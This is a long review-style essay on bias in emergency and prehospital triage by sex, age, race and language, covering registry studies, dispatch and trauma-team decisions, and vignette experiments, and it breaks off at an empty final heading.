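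Kuhn, Page and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of patient sex on triage for ischaemic heart disease*, found a similar difference in Australian records from 2005 to 2010. Nurses correctly triaged 61% of men and 51.4% of women with heart attacks. Correctly triaged men and women waited about equally long for treatment, but among those triaged incorrectly, men got treatment sooner. Much of women's extra delay therefore seems to depend on the triage decision.

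### Everyone who comes in with chest pain

Triage nurses have to decide how urgently patients with chest pain need care before anyone knows who is having a heart attack. *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 64,404 adults with chest pain in Western Australia. Australian guidance puts pain that is probably cardiac in category 2 of a five-category scale, meaning care should start within 10 minutes. Nurses put about 85% of men and about 85% of women in that category.

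The researchers matched 29,637 women with the same number of men of similar age and medical history. Nurses put 0.9% of the women and 2.1% of the men in category 1, the most urgent, and 14.5% of the women and 12.5% of the men in categories 3 to 5, the least urgent.

But the women were also at lower risk. In the full group, 4.4% of women and 9.2% of men died or were diagnosed with acute coronary syndrome within 30 days of leaving the emergency department. Doctors ordered troponin, the blood test for heart damage, for 43.1% of women and 44.9% of men, so less testing of women can hardly explain the difference. Among matched patients who had one of these outcomes, nurses had put 3.6% of women and 2.3% of men in categories 3 to 5, but the overall difference in triage between the sexes could have been due to chance.

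The gap is much smaller in Western Australia than in Victoria. One reason may be that the Western Australian study covers only patients who complained of chest pain, for whom the guidance is firm. The Victorian study also includes people whose heart attack looked like something else.

Patients can wait longer for reasons other than a less urgent triage level. TCTMD's *Acute MI Workup in Emergency Departments Varies by Sex and Race* describes a US study by the physician Darcy Banco and colleagues of 4,152 chest-pain visits by adults aged 18 to 55. Nurses gave an immediate or emergency level to 19.1% of women and 23.3% of men, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for clinical features. Women still waited longer to see a doctor or other provider.

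Banco's team also compared waits by race and sex together. The average wait was 34 minutes for White men, 44 for men of colour, 43 for White women and 58 for women of colour. About nine in ten of the patients of colour were Black. If the delays associated with race and sex added up, women of colour would have waited about 53 minutes, 5 fewer than they did. These are crude averages, and the 5-minute difference may be due to chance.

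After adjustment, triage levels did not differ by race either, though patients of colour still waited longer. This may be because they more often go to crowded hospitals. In American Heart Association News' *Women and Black adults wait longer to be seen in the ER* (2022), Banco asks whether the quality of particular hospitals matters. The cardiologist Noel Bairey Merz, who was not involved in the study, told TCTMD that women's longer waits could have been appropriate, and that this can't be ruled out without data on outcomes. She was less willing to accept the delay for Black men, who have a higher risk of heart attack than White men.

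### Three ways to count undertriage

A study of age helps explain why results for women conflict. In *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, Nguyen (2026) used records of 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Nguyen counted patients as critically ill if they died in the hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours, and counted these patients as undertriaged if the nurse had assigned them ESI level 3, 4 or 5.

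The table below gives three crude rates calculated from the Boston and Western Australian records. "Low priority" means level or category 3 to 5. "Seriously ill" patients are those who were critically ill in Boston, or who died or had acute coronary syndrome within 30 days in Western Australia.

| Measure | Women with chest pain | Men with chest pain | Aged 80 and over, Boston | Aged 18–64, Boston |
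|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the seriously ill, share given a low priority | 4.2% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| Of those given a low priority, share seriously ill | 1.3% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Of all patients, share both seriously ill and given a low priority | 0.19% | 0.26% | 1.42% | 0.55% |

Nurses in Western Australia missed a larger share of the seriously ill women than of the seriously ill men, but far fewer women were seriously ill, so fewer of the women in the waiting room were in danger. In Boston, nurses were better at spotting serious illness in the oldest patients than in younger patients, but so many of the oldest patients were seriously ill that more of them ended up waiting with a low priority.

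Heart attack studies use the first measure and report that women do worse. The Kaiser rates are based on the third, which counts undertriaged patients as a share of all visits. Both findings can be right, because if men at Kaiser were seriously ill more often than women, nurses would have undertriaged a larger share of men's visits even if they were equally good at recognising illness in both sexes. Adjusting for vital signs and past illness may remove only part of that effect.

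The mix of complaints also matters, because heart attacks are a small part of emergency care. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 96,071 visits for all complaints at a Brazilian hospital where the treating doctor entered a second ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing what care the patient had needed. Among patients whom nurses had put on level 3, women had 19% lower odds than men of belonging on level 1 or 2. Among those on level 1 or 2, women had 40% higher odds of belonging on a less urgent level. The undertriage result agrees with the Kaiser finding, although the two studies judged triage accuracy quite differently. Chest pain made undertriage more likely in the Brazilian study, so triage for chest pain may not be a good guide to how nurses treat women with other problems. Madsen, Choo and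 colleagues (2014), in *Lack of Gender Disparities in Emergency Department Triage of Acute Stroke Patients*, found no difference between the sexes in stroke triage.

Records from Bordeaux suggest a third reason. Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues analysed 273,151 adult visits there and found that nurses gave women the middle levels more often and men the extreme levels more often. Women were less likely than men to get level 1 rather than 2, 2 rather than 3, 4 rather than 3, or 5 rather than 4. The analysis adjusts only for the patient's age and the nurse's sex, so differences in patients' complaints may explain the pattern. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a study of heart attacks would detect women's disadvantage at the urgent end. The Kaiser study would also detect men's disadvantage at the less urgent end, since many of its undertriaged patients were on levels 4 and 5.

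### Whether lower risk justifies a lower priority

For patients with chest pain, being male adds to risk even once the nurse knows the other factors, a question left open in the earlier discussion of the modified French scale. *Evaluating Sex Disparities in the Emergency Department Management of Patients* (2021) compares men and women with similar results on the HEART score, which doctors use to grade the risk of a heart attack or similar event. Men had such events more often in every risk category, including the lowest, where the rates were 0.4% for men and 0.1% for women.

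ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later US study of 40,979 people with chest pain at 25 emergency departments. Within 30 days, 2.4% of women and 5.2% of men had died or had a heart attack. After adjustment for other heart risks and the first troponin result, women's odds were still 35% lower. Doctors gave women fewer further heart tests, so they may have missed some women's heart attacks, but the figures include deaths regardless of testing.

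A nurse who has one bed and two patients with chest pain who differ only in sex would therefore be acting on the probabilities by giving it to the man. Such choices could produce some of the gap in the heart attack studies without any prejudice. But a woman who is having a heart attack needs treatment as urgently as a man does, and the average risk of other women does not make her wait safer. Under the ESI handbook, nurses should also be more alert to possible heart trouble in women, so a nurse who gives women lower priority because of their sex is departing from it. The records cannot show how many nurses do this, or how much of the gap comes from symptoms that were harder to interpret.

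### Older patients and the choice of yardstick

The Kaiser and Boston studies both count undertriage as a share of all patients, but their results for age conflict. The Kaiser rate is slightly lower at 80 and over than at 18 to 29, while in Boston the rate for the oldest patients was more than twice that of adults under 65. The results probably differ because the studies count different things as errors. In the Kaiser study, a level 4 patient who has two routine tests counts as undertriaged, while a level 3 patient can have any number of them without being counted. Younger adults are far more exposed to this kind of error because they are more often placed on the less urgent levels. In Boston, nurses put 9% of patients aged 18 to 64 on level 4 or 5, but only 1.4% of those aged 80 and over.

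The overtriage rate also depends on how overtriage is defined. Kaiser's rate is low for the oldest patients because they usually need several tests, so level 2 or 3 counts as correct. Nguyen found that nurses gave level 1 or 2 to 51% of the oldest patients who did not become critically ill, compared with 31% of those under 65, so by that measure overtriage is more common among the oldest patients.

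A measure based on treatment can also miss older people who were dying but did not receive intensive care, perhaps because they or their doctors had decided against it. In Boston, 11% of critically ill patients aged 80 and over had not entered intensive care within 24 hours and counted as critically ill only because they died, compared with 4% of those under 65. The Kaiser rules count deaths in the emergency department but not later deaths in hospital, so they probably understate undertriage among the oldest patients.

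The Brazilian study found more undertriage among older patients. Among patients on level 3, those aged 70 or over had 50% higher odds than those under 30 of needing a more urgent level, and among patients on levels 4 and 5 their odds were 2.2 times as high. These figures compare patients whom nurses had given the same priority, the second measure in the table above. The Boston figures also look worst for older people on that measure, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

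Some of the evidence for undertriage in old age includes no younger patients for comparison. *Effect of age adjustment on two triage methods* cites a study in which the ESI identified fewer than half of the older adults who needed lifesaving procedures. This may not be a problem of age, because the Kaiser nurses did no better with adults in general. Of all the patients who received lifesaving care within an hour of arrival, nurses had rated 61% as less urgent than level 1, mostly as level 2.

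Nguyen's comparison is more useful because it also measures how well triage ranks patients within the same age group. When a patient who became critically ill was compared with one who did not, the nurse had given the ill patient the more urgent level 82% of the time if both were under 65, and 75% of the time if both were 80 or over, counting ties as half. Nurses were therefore less able to tell which of the oldest patients were in danger. The oldest patients are less often undertriaged when critically ill mainly because nurses are cautious and put more than half of all patients that age on level 1 or 2.

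### How illness in old age can mislead a fair nurse

Vital signs are one reason older patients are undertriaged. *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* notes that they may be normal in older people even when the disease is serious. The ESI handbook sets the same limits for heart rate, breathing and oxygen for all adults, so a nurse can apply them correctly and still miss a serious illness. Medication can also hide signs of illness, as with the woman whose steroids might have hidden an infection from a cat bite.

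The complaint may also fit many illnesses. Older patients often come in with general weakness, confusion or vague abdominal pain, according to *Triage and hospitalization outcomes in the geriatric population of an emergency department*. Each can come from a minor illness or a fatal one. If a patient says only that she feels weak, the nurse has no single dangerous condition to suspect, and will probably predict that she needs a few tests and choose level 3.

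Confusion is also difficult to triage, because new confusion puts a patient on ESI level 2 but long-standing confusion from dementia does not. A nurse who hasn't met the patient before has to guess which it is, unless a relative or carer can describe how the patient was yesterday. A confused patient may also leave out the most important symptom. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot capture confusion well, so they would count a confused patient wrongly left on level 3 as undertriaged only if the patient later needed urgent treatment.

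Heart attacks can be just as hard to recognise. In *The 2021 AHA/ACC Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain*, a commentary on the guideline of the same name, cardiologists note that people over 75 may come in after a fall or a faint. A study led by the Toronto researcher Clare Atzema, reported in Relias Media's *Which acute MI patients are most at risk for mistriage*, found that nurses were more likely to give a low priority to heart attack patients who were elderly, female or diabetic. Atzema says that about a third of heart attacks come without chest pain. A nurse in the same article recalls a woman whose only complaint was back pain. She had no breathlessness or nausea and no family history of heart disease, and staff discovered her major heart attack only because they did a routine ECG before admitting her.

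*Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* names two main pitfalls: failing to follow the ESI's steps and overlooking high-risk situations. Beliefs about age may also contribute. Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed French nurses, some of whom thought that elderly people were "more resistant to pain". This belief could lead a nurse to underestimate an older patient's modest complaint, or to take it more seriously.

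Older women may also wait slightly longer than older men for a nurse to assess them. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* (Hindiyeh, Kurd and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,447 visits to a Jerusalem hospital. Women waited an average of 10.9 minutes to see the triage nurse and men 10.3, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter clinically. The gap was widest among patients aged 85 and over, where women had 21% lower odds than men of seeing the nurse within 15 minutes.

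## Ambulance crews, dispatchers and the choice of trauma centre

An injured person may go through four triage decisions before reaching a hospital bed. A dispatcher decides how quickly to send help, an ambulance crew judges how badly the patient is hurt, the crew chooses a hospital, and staff there decide whether to have a trauma team waiting. Each decision affects the next. If the dispatcher underestimates an injury, the patient may get a less qualified crew, which is more likely to miss it.

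Most studies of these decisions judge them by the injuries that doctors later found. Staff grade each injury, and the Injury Severity Score adds the squares of the grades for the worst injury in each of up to three of the most badly injured parts of the body. The maximum is 75, and a score above 15 counts as severe because about one in ten such patients die. A newer version counts the three worst injuries even if they are all in the same part of the body. These scores depend less on doctors' choices than the treatment-based rules in the hospital studies do, although they still miss injuries that nobody scans for.

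### The emergency call

The dispatcher has the least information. A caller can usually describe what happened, the patient's approximate age and whether the patient is awake. In Norway, nurses and paramedics with extra training take these calls and use a national index to set the priority. In towns, an ambulance should normally arrive within 12 minutes for an acute case and 30 minutes for an urgent one.

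Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues (2025), in *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, checked the priority given to 3,633 injured people in the Oslo region. Dispatchers gave too low a priority to 15% of those with severe injuries. The odds of this error were 1.69 times as high for people over 66 as for adults aged 16 to 66, after adjustment for sex, cause of injury, consciousness, severity and how remote the area was. The odds for people over 66 were 7.69 times as high as for children, but dispatchers had underrated fewer than five severely injured children, so the true figure could be anywhere from under 2 to over 30.

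The cause of the injury mattered more than age. Severely injured people who had fallen from a low height had 7.4 times the odds of being given a low priority as those hurt in traffic. Most of the low-priority patients who had fallen this way were elderly. Because the adjusted figure for age leaves out the effect of falls, it understates how often dispatchers underrate older people's injuries in practice.

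Women had 81% higher odds than men of being given too low a priority. The analysis uses only three broad age bands, so part of this gap could still be due to age if the women over 66 were older than the men over 66. In interviews for *Do emergency medical dispatchers choose the same response to serious injury*, Norwegian dispatchers said that they followed the national criteria and that a patient's sex had little or no influence. People are poor at recognising their own biases, but the criteria could also produce the gap even if dispatchers applied them without bias.

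The priority also affects who comes. A physician led the treatment in 23% of high-priority cases and 3% of low-priority ones.

### The crew's assessment

Ambulance crews can check blood pressure, breathing and consciousness, look for wounds, and ask about illnesses and medicines. *Prehospital undertriage of older injured patients in western Switzerland* (Poncet, Carron and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of 37,906 injured adults attended by ambulance or helicopter in the canton of Vaud. Nearly half were 75 or older, and most of these had fallen from a low height.

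The researchers estimated each patient's risk of death from facts available at the scene rather than waiting for hospital diagnoses. They counted a high-risk patient as undertriaged unless the patient went to the regional trauma centre's resuscitation room with a trauma team present. Of 274 high-risk patients aged 75 or over, 206 were undertriaged. Their odds of undertriage were 6.6 times those of patients under 55 before adjustment and 1.81 times after it. Women's odds were 2.81 times men's before adjustment and 1.85 times after it.

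Older patients also got less help at the scene. Dispatchers or crews called in a physician-staffed unit for 3% of patients aged 75 or over, compared with 12% of those under 55. Crews gave morphine or fentanyl to 24% of the older group and 36% of the younger group. These figures are unadjusted, and a minor fall may not require a physician or a strong painkiller.

*Low-energy, high risk* (Az, 2024), a letter about the study, asks whether older people fared worse than younger people with the same kind of injury, since falls might explain the whole difference. The study's adjusted model accounts for falls, traffic accidents and high-energy injuries, so falls alone are an unlikely explanation, although separate results for each kind of injury would be more convincing. Az also points out that the study omits people who called for help but never received an ambulance. If dispatchers turned away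 more older callers, the true gap is wider.

A study from Stockholm found an even larger difference between the sexes. Men had 2.75 times the odds of women of being taken to hospital as a high priority, after adjustment for the cause of injury, according to *Do emergency medical dispatchers choose the same response to serious injury*. The Stockholm paper itself, *Do male and female trauma patients receive the same prehospital care?*, reports no difference between men and women in airway care, fluids, pain relief or neck support. Crews seem to have treated men and women in much the same way but to have judged men's injuries more urgent.

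### The choice of hospital

Trauma centres have the staff and equipment to treat severe injuries at any hour, but a crew may have to drive past a nearer hospital to reach one. The 2021 review *Under-triage of older trauma patients in prehospital care* covers 23 studies, 21 American and two Australian. It reports that older patients reach trauma centres less often and that the gap grows with age.

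Some of these patients met the official criteria for a trauma centre but went elsewhere, so the failure came after the criteria had correctly identified them. In one of the Australian studies, 88% of younger patients with major injuries who met the criteria went to a trauma centre, compared with 67% of older ones. In a US study, the figure for older patients was 38%.

Prejudice is one possible reason. When researchers in one US study asked ambulance and hospital staff why this happened, 20% mentioned poor training in the care of older patients and 10% unfamiliarity with the protocol. Only 5% mentioned a feeling that older people were not worth the extra expense. Staff may be reluctant to admit to this, so the true figure is probably higher.

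Patients' own wishes may matter more. In another study in the review, the patient or a relative made the choice for 73% of older patients. A crew that takes an injured woman to the local hospital at her request has shown no bias, although she may not know how badly hurt she is.

*Sex and gender bias in major trauma care* (Ghika-Nanchen, Marzorati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 articles and concluded that women are less likely to reach a trauma centre. Only two of the studies on this point, the Stockholm study and one from Toronto, adjusted for injury severity, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. In the Toronto study, women's odds of admission to a trauma centre were 13% lower than men's after adjustment for age, other illnesses, cause and severity. The gap appeared for every cause except penetrating injuries such as stab wounds, which crews can assess with less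 doubt.

Holst, Perman and colleagues (2016), in *Undertriage of Trauma-Related Deaths in U.S. Emergency Departments*, studied injured adults who died before being admitted. Even in cities, 36% of these deaths were at hospitals that were not trauma centres. Women had 17% lower odds than men of reaching a trauma centre, and people who had fallen had half the odds of those hurt in traffic. Some crews may rightly have gone to the nearest hospital because the patient could not breathe.

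### Alerting the trauma team

A trauma team includes surgeons, an anaesthesiologist, nurses and a radiographer, who leave other work to meet the ambulance. At Ulleval University Hospital in Oslo, crews reported their findings to the dispatch centre, which passed them to an emergency department nurse. The nurse called the team if the patient met written criteria.

Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009), in *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, studied 2,221 severely injured patients who arrived at the centre between 2001 and 2007. Staff failed to call the trauma team for 6% of patients under 55, 15% of those aged 55 to 70, and 34% of those over 70. After adjustment, the odds of this undertriage were 5.41 times as high for patients over 70 as for those under 55. This is the largest well-supported gap in the studies of field triage.

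The same study shows how a difference in age can produce a difference between men and women. Staff failed to call the team for 14.7% of women and 8.2% of men, so the odds of this failure were 1.91 times as high for women. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.25, a difference that could have been due to chance. Rehn and colleagues attribute the change to age, because the women were older.

A rough calculation shows that age differences alone could produce a gap between men and women. Staff failed to call the team for about 7% of patients aged 70 or under and 34% of older ones. Suppose those rates were the same for both sexes, but 5% of the men and 25% of the women were over 70, which would fit the total number of patients over 70 in the study. About 9% of men and 14% of women would then be undertriaged, giving women about 1.7 times the odds, even though staff treated men and women of the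 same age alike.

However, the figure of 1.25 also reflects adjustment for falls, vital signs and crew type, so age may not account for the whole change. Adjusting for crew type could also hide a bias. Patients who arrived with an anaesthetist were undertriaged 2% of the time, compared with 17% of the time for those who came with paramedics. If dispatchers sent anaesthetists less readily to women, that would be part of women's disadvantage, and the adjustment would remove it from the figure. Even if age explains most of the gap, staff still missed these women's injuries.

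Undertriage may have caused some deaths. Patients without a trauma team had 2.34 times the odds of dying within 30 days compared with equally injured patients who had one. But that figure isn't adjusted for age, and the patients without a team were much older.

### Race and language

Race is harder to study in field triage because where people live affects which hospital they reach. In Holst and colleagues' study of urban deaths, the odds of having reached a trauma centre were about half as high for people from the richest areas as for people from the poorest. One possible reason is that many trauma centres are in inner cities. A study that ignores distance could therefore miss a bias against people who live close to a trauma centre.

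The American results in the 2021 review conflict. In one study of patients aged 55 and over, Asian and Pacific Islander patients were more likely to go to a trauma centre (odds ratio 2.51) and Black patients were less likely (odds ratio 0.75), though the difference for Black patients could be due to chance. In a national study of patients aged 65 and over, Asian and Hispanic patients had about 30% higher odds of undertriage than White patients.

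*Association of Race/Ethnicity With Emergency Department Destination of Emergency Medical Services Transport* (Hanchate, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2019) accounted for distance by comparing people from the same zip code. It used data on 864,750 people insured by Medicare, which mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. Ambulances took 61.3% of White patients to the area's usual emergency department. The share was 5.3 percentage points lower for Black patients and 2.5 points lower for Hispanic patients, perhaps because patients asked for the hospital where their own doctors worked. The comparison doesn't show which hospital was better for the patient, so it is evidence of a disparity but not of undertriage.

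Pain relief does not depend on distance, and it requires the crew to judge how much a patient is suffering. Loss, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) note in *Prehospital Intervention Among Black Patients With Traumatic Injury in Los Angeles County* that race appears to influence how much pain medication patients without injuries receive before hospital, but that its role in the prehospital care of injured patients had been studied much less.

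Research on language is also thin, and *Perceptions of Prehospital Care for Patients With Limited English Proficiency* notes that most findings on outcomes concern emergency calls and heart emergencies. The most useful example is *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, which compares two scripts that Los Angeles dispatchers used for cardiac arrest calls and reports how often dispatchers got callers to give chest compressions.

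| | Callers with limited English | Other callers |
|---|---|---|
| Old script: dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 73% | 73% |
| Old script: caller gave compressions | 28% | 55% |
| New script: dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 91% | 78% |
| New script: caller gave compressions | 69% | 67% |

With the old script, dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest as often for callers with limited English as for other callers, so the language barrier caused harm later, when dispatchers had to explain what to do. The gap between the two groups disappeared with the new script. Only 61 callers had limited English, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but prejudice among dispatchers is unlikely to have caused a gap that a change of script removed.

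### Biased protocols and biased judgement

A protocol is biased if people who follow it exactly still give one group a lower priority than others with the same need. Judgement is biased if people depart from the protocol, or use the discretion it allows, in ways that disadvantage one group. An AI system that imitates the most careful crews will still learn any bias in the protocol they follow.

Many protocols use heart rate and blood pressure limits that suit younger bodies. *The 2023 WSES guidelines on the management of trauma* cite a study of about 4,300 injured patients in which deaths rose once the heart rate reached about 90 in people aged 65 or over, but not until 130 in people aged 17 to 35. Under Norway's 2017 national criteria, staff were to call a trauma team for a heart rate above 130, a limit that could miss older patients in danger. Norway has since dropped that limit.

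Buljo, Thorsen and Geisner (2026), in *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*, tested these criteria on 2,508 patients at a hospital in Bergen. They checked whether each patient met a criterion sufficient to call the trauma team, regardless of what staff had decided. Of the 384 severely injured patients, 44 met no such criterion, an undertriage rate of 11.5%. Thirty-three of those 44 met only a "patient factor", such as being over 60 or taking blood thinners, which the protocol does not treat as sufficient. Treating patient factors as sufficient would reduce undertriage to 2.9%.

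The protocol called for a full team for patients who met its car-crash criteria, but not for those whose most important criterion was being over 60. The crash criteria were the main reason for calling the team for 146 patients, of whom one was severely injured. Being over 60 was the most important criterion met by another 146 patients, of whom 24 were severely injured.

In Tromsø, by contrast, staff often did not follow the rules. Hønsi, Dehli and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway*, found 16 severely injured patients who had no trauma team, 14 of them after low falls. Ten of the 16 met criteria for calling one. The numbers are small, and for half of the patients nobody had the relevant information before the patient arrived, so poor communication may have played as large a part as poor judgement.

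*Undertriage in geriatric trauma*, a larger German study, reports a similar result, with 53.8% of older patients undertriaged despite a 2023 guideline meant to account for their age. Among those with a systolic blood pressure below 100 mmHg, 86% needed specialised trauma care, but only 39.5% were met by a trauma team.

### What age-specific criteria changed

The obvious way to correct a biased protocol is to change its limits. *Evaluation of elderly specific pre-hospital trauma triage criteria* (Boulton, Peel and colleagues, 2021) found eight sets of criteria for older patients, all American. Most raise the blood-pressure limit and treat slight confusion as a warning sign. Ohio's version is the best studied. The last two rows of this table show how well each set of criteria worked in patients aged 70 and over, according to the 2021 review of undertriage. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures consciousness,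 and a fully alert person scores 15.

| | Ohio's adult criteria | Ohio's criteria for older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 90 | Below 100 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 13 or less | 14 or less, with a known or suspected brain injury |
| Broken long bones | Two | One, after a vehicle crash |
| Falls from standing height | Not included | Included if there are signs of brain injury |
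| Severely injured patients identified | 61% | 93% |
| Other patients correctly ruled out | 61% | 49% |

In younger adults, the ordinary criteria identify 87% of the severely injured and rule out 44% of the rest. Separate limits for older and younger adults therefore produce more equal error rates than a single limit.

Age alone is a less efficient criterion. In one US study, sending everyone over 55 to a trauma centre would have caught one more severely injured person for every 60 to 65 others. The Bergen figures look much better, at about one in six, but probably only because the hospital's registry omits most older people who had minor injuries and no trauma team called.

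Ohio's new criteria changed little in practice. Researchers compared 15,664 older patients from the three years before Ohio adopted them with 18,835 from the three years after. Many more patients qualified for a trauma centre, but the share whom crews took straight to one rose by only 1%. The death rate was 7.1% before and 6.6% after, without adjustment for other changes. Crews' habits, patients' wishes and distance also affected the decisions, alongside the protocol.

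Some of those decisions may have been reasonable. In one study in the 2021 review, treatment at a trauma centre was linked to a 55% lower risk of death in the first week for patients aged 55 to 64, and 35% lower for those aged 65 and over. Another study found no difference in older patients' deaths after 60 days, but it included only 41 deaths. Buljo and colleagues add that many older people with head injuries after low falls are not suitable for surgery. If older patients gain less from a trauma centre, sending fewer of them there is not entirely a bias, although the 35% figure suggests that it still harms many of them.

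Hospitals have also adjusted their own criteria for calling a trauma team. *Trauma as a critical condition in the very old*, a 2026 review, reports that these changes have not prevented undertriage, but that most are associated with better outcomes for severely injured older patients.

### Training the crews

A trauma centre in South Korea's Gyeonggi Province tried to improve ambulance crews' judgement. From 2016, its surgeons ran a 24-hour hotline that crews could call from the scene. They also gave crews feedback when patients arrived, and the centre held 38 formal training sessions over six years. *Right patient to the right place* (Choi, Huh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of severely injured patients whom crews did not take directly to the centre fell from 32.7% in 2016 to 6.3% in 2021.

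The number of undertriaged patients hardly changed, however, from 55 of 168 in the first year to 52 of 820 in the last. The rate fell because crews brought in many more severely injured patients directly. The programme may well have been meant to achieve this, but the centre was also new and would have become better known anyway. The registry mainly covers patients who reached the centre at some point, so it misses people who stayed at other hospitals. The study had no comparison region without the programme, and South Korea was improving its trauma care nationally at the same time.

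The figures also do not distinguish the effect of training from the effect of advice. A crew that phones a trauma surgeon may choose the right hospital because it has learned to recognise severe injuries, or because the surgeon made the decision.

Across all six years, 39% of undertriaged patients were in their mid-sixties or older, compared with 21% of correctly triaged patients. Women made up 31.5% of undertriaged patients and 21% of correctly triaged ones. Choi and colleagues do not break down the yearly rates by age or sex, so the programme may have reduced undertriage without narrowing either gap.

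## Experiments that show clinicians the same case with a different patient

Hospital and ambulance records rarely contain two patients who differ only in race or sex. Researchers adjust for age, vital signs and complaint, but critics can usually name a factor they left out. Experiments avoid this problem by using invented patients. Every clinician judges the same symptoms and vital signs, but the patient's race or sex is assigned at random. With enough clinicians, the groups that see each version are similar on average. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change of patient must be the reason.

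Clinicians in a paired-case test may notice when a case is repeated with a new name, so many experimenters show each clinician only one version and compare the averages for the two versions. This measures bias in the whole group but cannot identify which clinicians are biased. Researchers can more easily show both versions to an AI system, as Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues did in *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025).

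### One case of chest pain, eight faces

In the summer of 2023, Coisy and colleagues gave 1,563 emergency staff a case of chest pain with one of eight pictures of the patient. Half of the respondents were emergency physicians, 39% were nurses and the rest were physicians in training. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les préjugés ont la peau dure* reports that the respondents worked in France, Switzerland, Belgium and Monaco, and that an AI system made the pictures. Each respondent chose a triage level from 1 (immediate treatment) to 5 (a wait of up to two hours). *Do emergency medicine health care workers rate triage level of chest pain* (2024) reports the results.

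| Patient in the picture | Share given level 1 or 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 62% | Comparison group |
| Woman | 49% | 13 points lower (8 to 18 lower) |
| White | 58% | Comparison group |
| Black | 47% | 11 points lower (4 to 18 lower) |
| Southeast Asian | 55% | 3 points lower (10 lower to 5 higher) |
| North African | 61% | 3 points higher (4 lower to 10 higher) |

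In *Biais au tri*, a talk about the experiment at Geneva's university hospital, Sultan and Moritz (2024) present a case in which the patient's face could affect the triage decision. A 50-year-old woman has had chest pain since the morning and finds it hard to describe. She seems short of breath and is anxious about family problems. She had major depression two years earlier and has quit smoking. Her blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level are all normal, so her triage level depends on whether the nurse suspects a heart problem or anxiety.

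Coisy's respondents were almost evenly split, with 55% choosing level 1 or 2 and 45% a less urgent level. Bias is easiest to detect in such a case because even a slight bias can change many answers. The same bias would change fewer answers about a patient whom nearly everyone puts on level 2, so the 13-point gap is probably larger than the gap between men and women with chest pain in general.

The experiment is better evidence of racial bias than of sex bias. Men with chest pain have more heart attacks than women with the same risk score, so some respondents may have treated the patient's sex as a clue to the diagnosis. Similar reasoning would not justify giving Black patients a lower priority, since Black men have a higher risk of heart attack than White men.

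However, only two of the eight pictures showed a Black patient and only two a White one. If one of those faces looked calmer or less sincere, the effect of that face would look like an effect of race. *Learning to Unveil*, a study of education about bias, cites research in which people with untrustworthy-looking faces were less likely to get priority in emergency units. Using several faces for each group would have made it easier to rule out the effect of a particular face.

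### Women's heart attacks on paper

Cynthia Arslanian-Engoren, a nursing researcher at the University of Michigan, had reason to expect a difference between the sexes. In her focus groups for *Gender and age bias in triage decisions*, emergency nurses admitted that a heart attack was not the first diagnosis they considered for middle-aged women. She says in *Atypical MI symptoms in women mean delays* that nurses told her they first thought of gallbladder problems or anxiety when the patient was a woman.

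In *Patient cues that predict nurses' triage decisions for acute coronary syndromes* (Arslanian-Engoren, 2005), emergency nurses given written cases were equally likely to triage men and women as having a possible heart attack, though they relied on slightly different signs for each sex. Nurses blamed the gallbladder for the symptoms of 13 patients, 11 of them women, but this was too rare to affect the overall result. By contrast, an earlier triage study found that nurses took symptoms suggesting a heart attack more seriously in men, according to *Contact characteristics and factors associated with the degree of urgency*.

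How much information clinicians have may help explain such conflicts. In *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*, surgeons imagined that a nurse had woken them at night about a patient who had recently had an operation. Each new question described symptoms that pointed more clearly to a heart attack. At the first question, 56% of those with a male patient mentioned a heart attack, compared with 32% of those with a female patient. By the last question, the figures were 86% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

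If triage works the same way, the patient's sex should affect the nurse's decision most when the nurse has little other information. But 135 participants had the male case and only 50 had the female one. An even random split would almost never produce such unequal groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Filmed patients and the ESI

American researchers tested directly whether a patient's race affects triage levels in *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities by Race* (2026), a conference abstract. They filmed three versions of each of four cases, with a White, a Black or a Hispanic actor as the patient, and took the correct level from the ESI handbook. At five emergency departments, 191 nurses watched one version of each case and gave 721 ratings.

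Nurses undertriaged White patients in 18% of ratings, Black patients in 22% and Hispanic patients in 24%. Differences at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. After adjustment for the case, nurse, hospital and actor's sex, the odds of undertriage were 68% higher for Hispanic patients and 53% higher for Black patients than for White patients. Only the Hispanic figure was statistically significant, and only barely, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 182% higher.

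The estimates for Hispanic and Black patients are close together, and the experiment is too small to measure either well, so it does not show that nurses are biased against Hispanic patients but not Black ones. Nurses also thought Hispanic patients less likely to need admission, rating it very likely 37% of the time, compared with 49% for White patients. But where nurses would send patients, such as to a room or back to the waiting room, did not differ by the patient's race.

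### Judging how much pain someone is in

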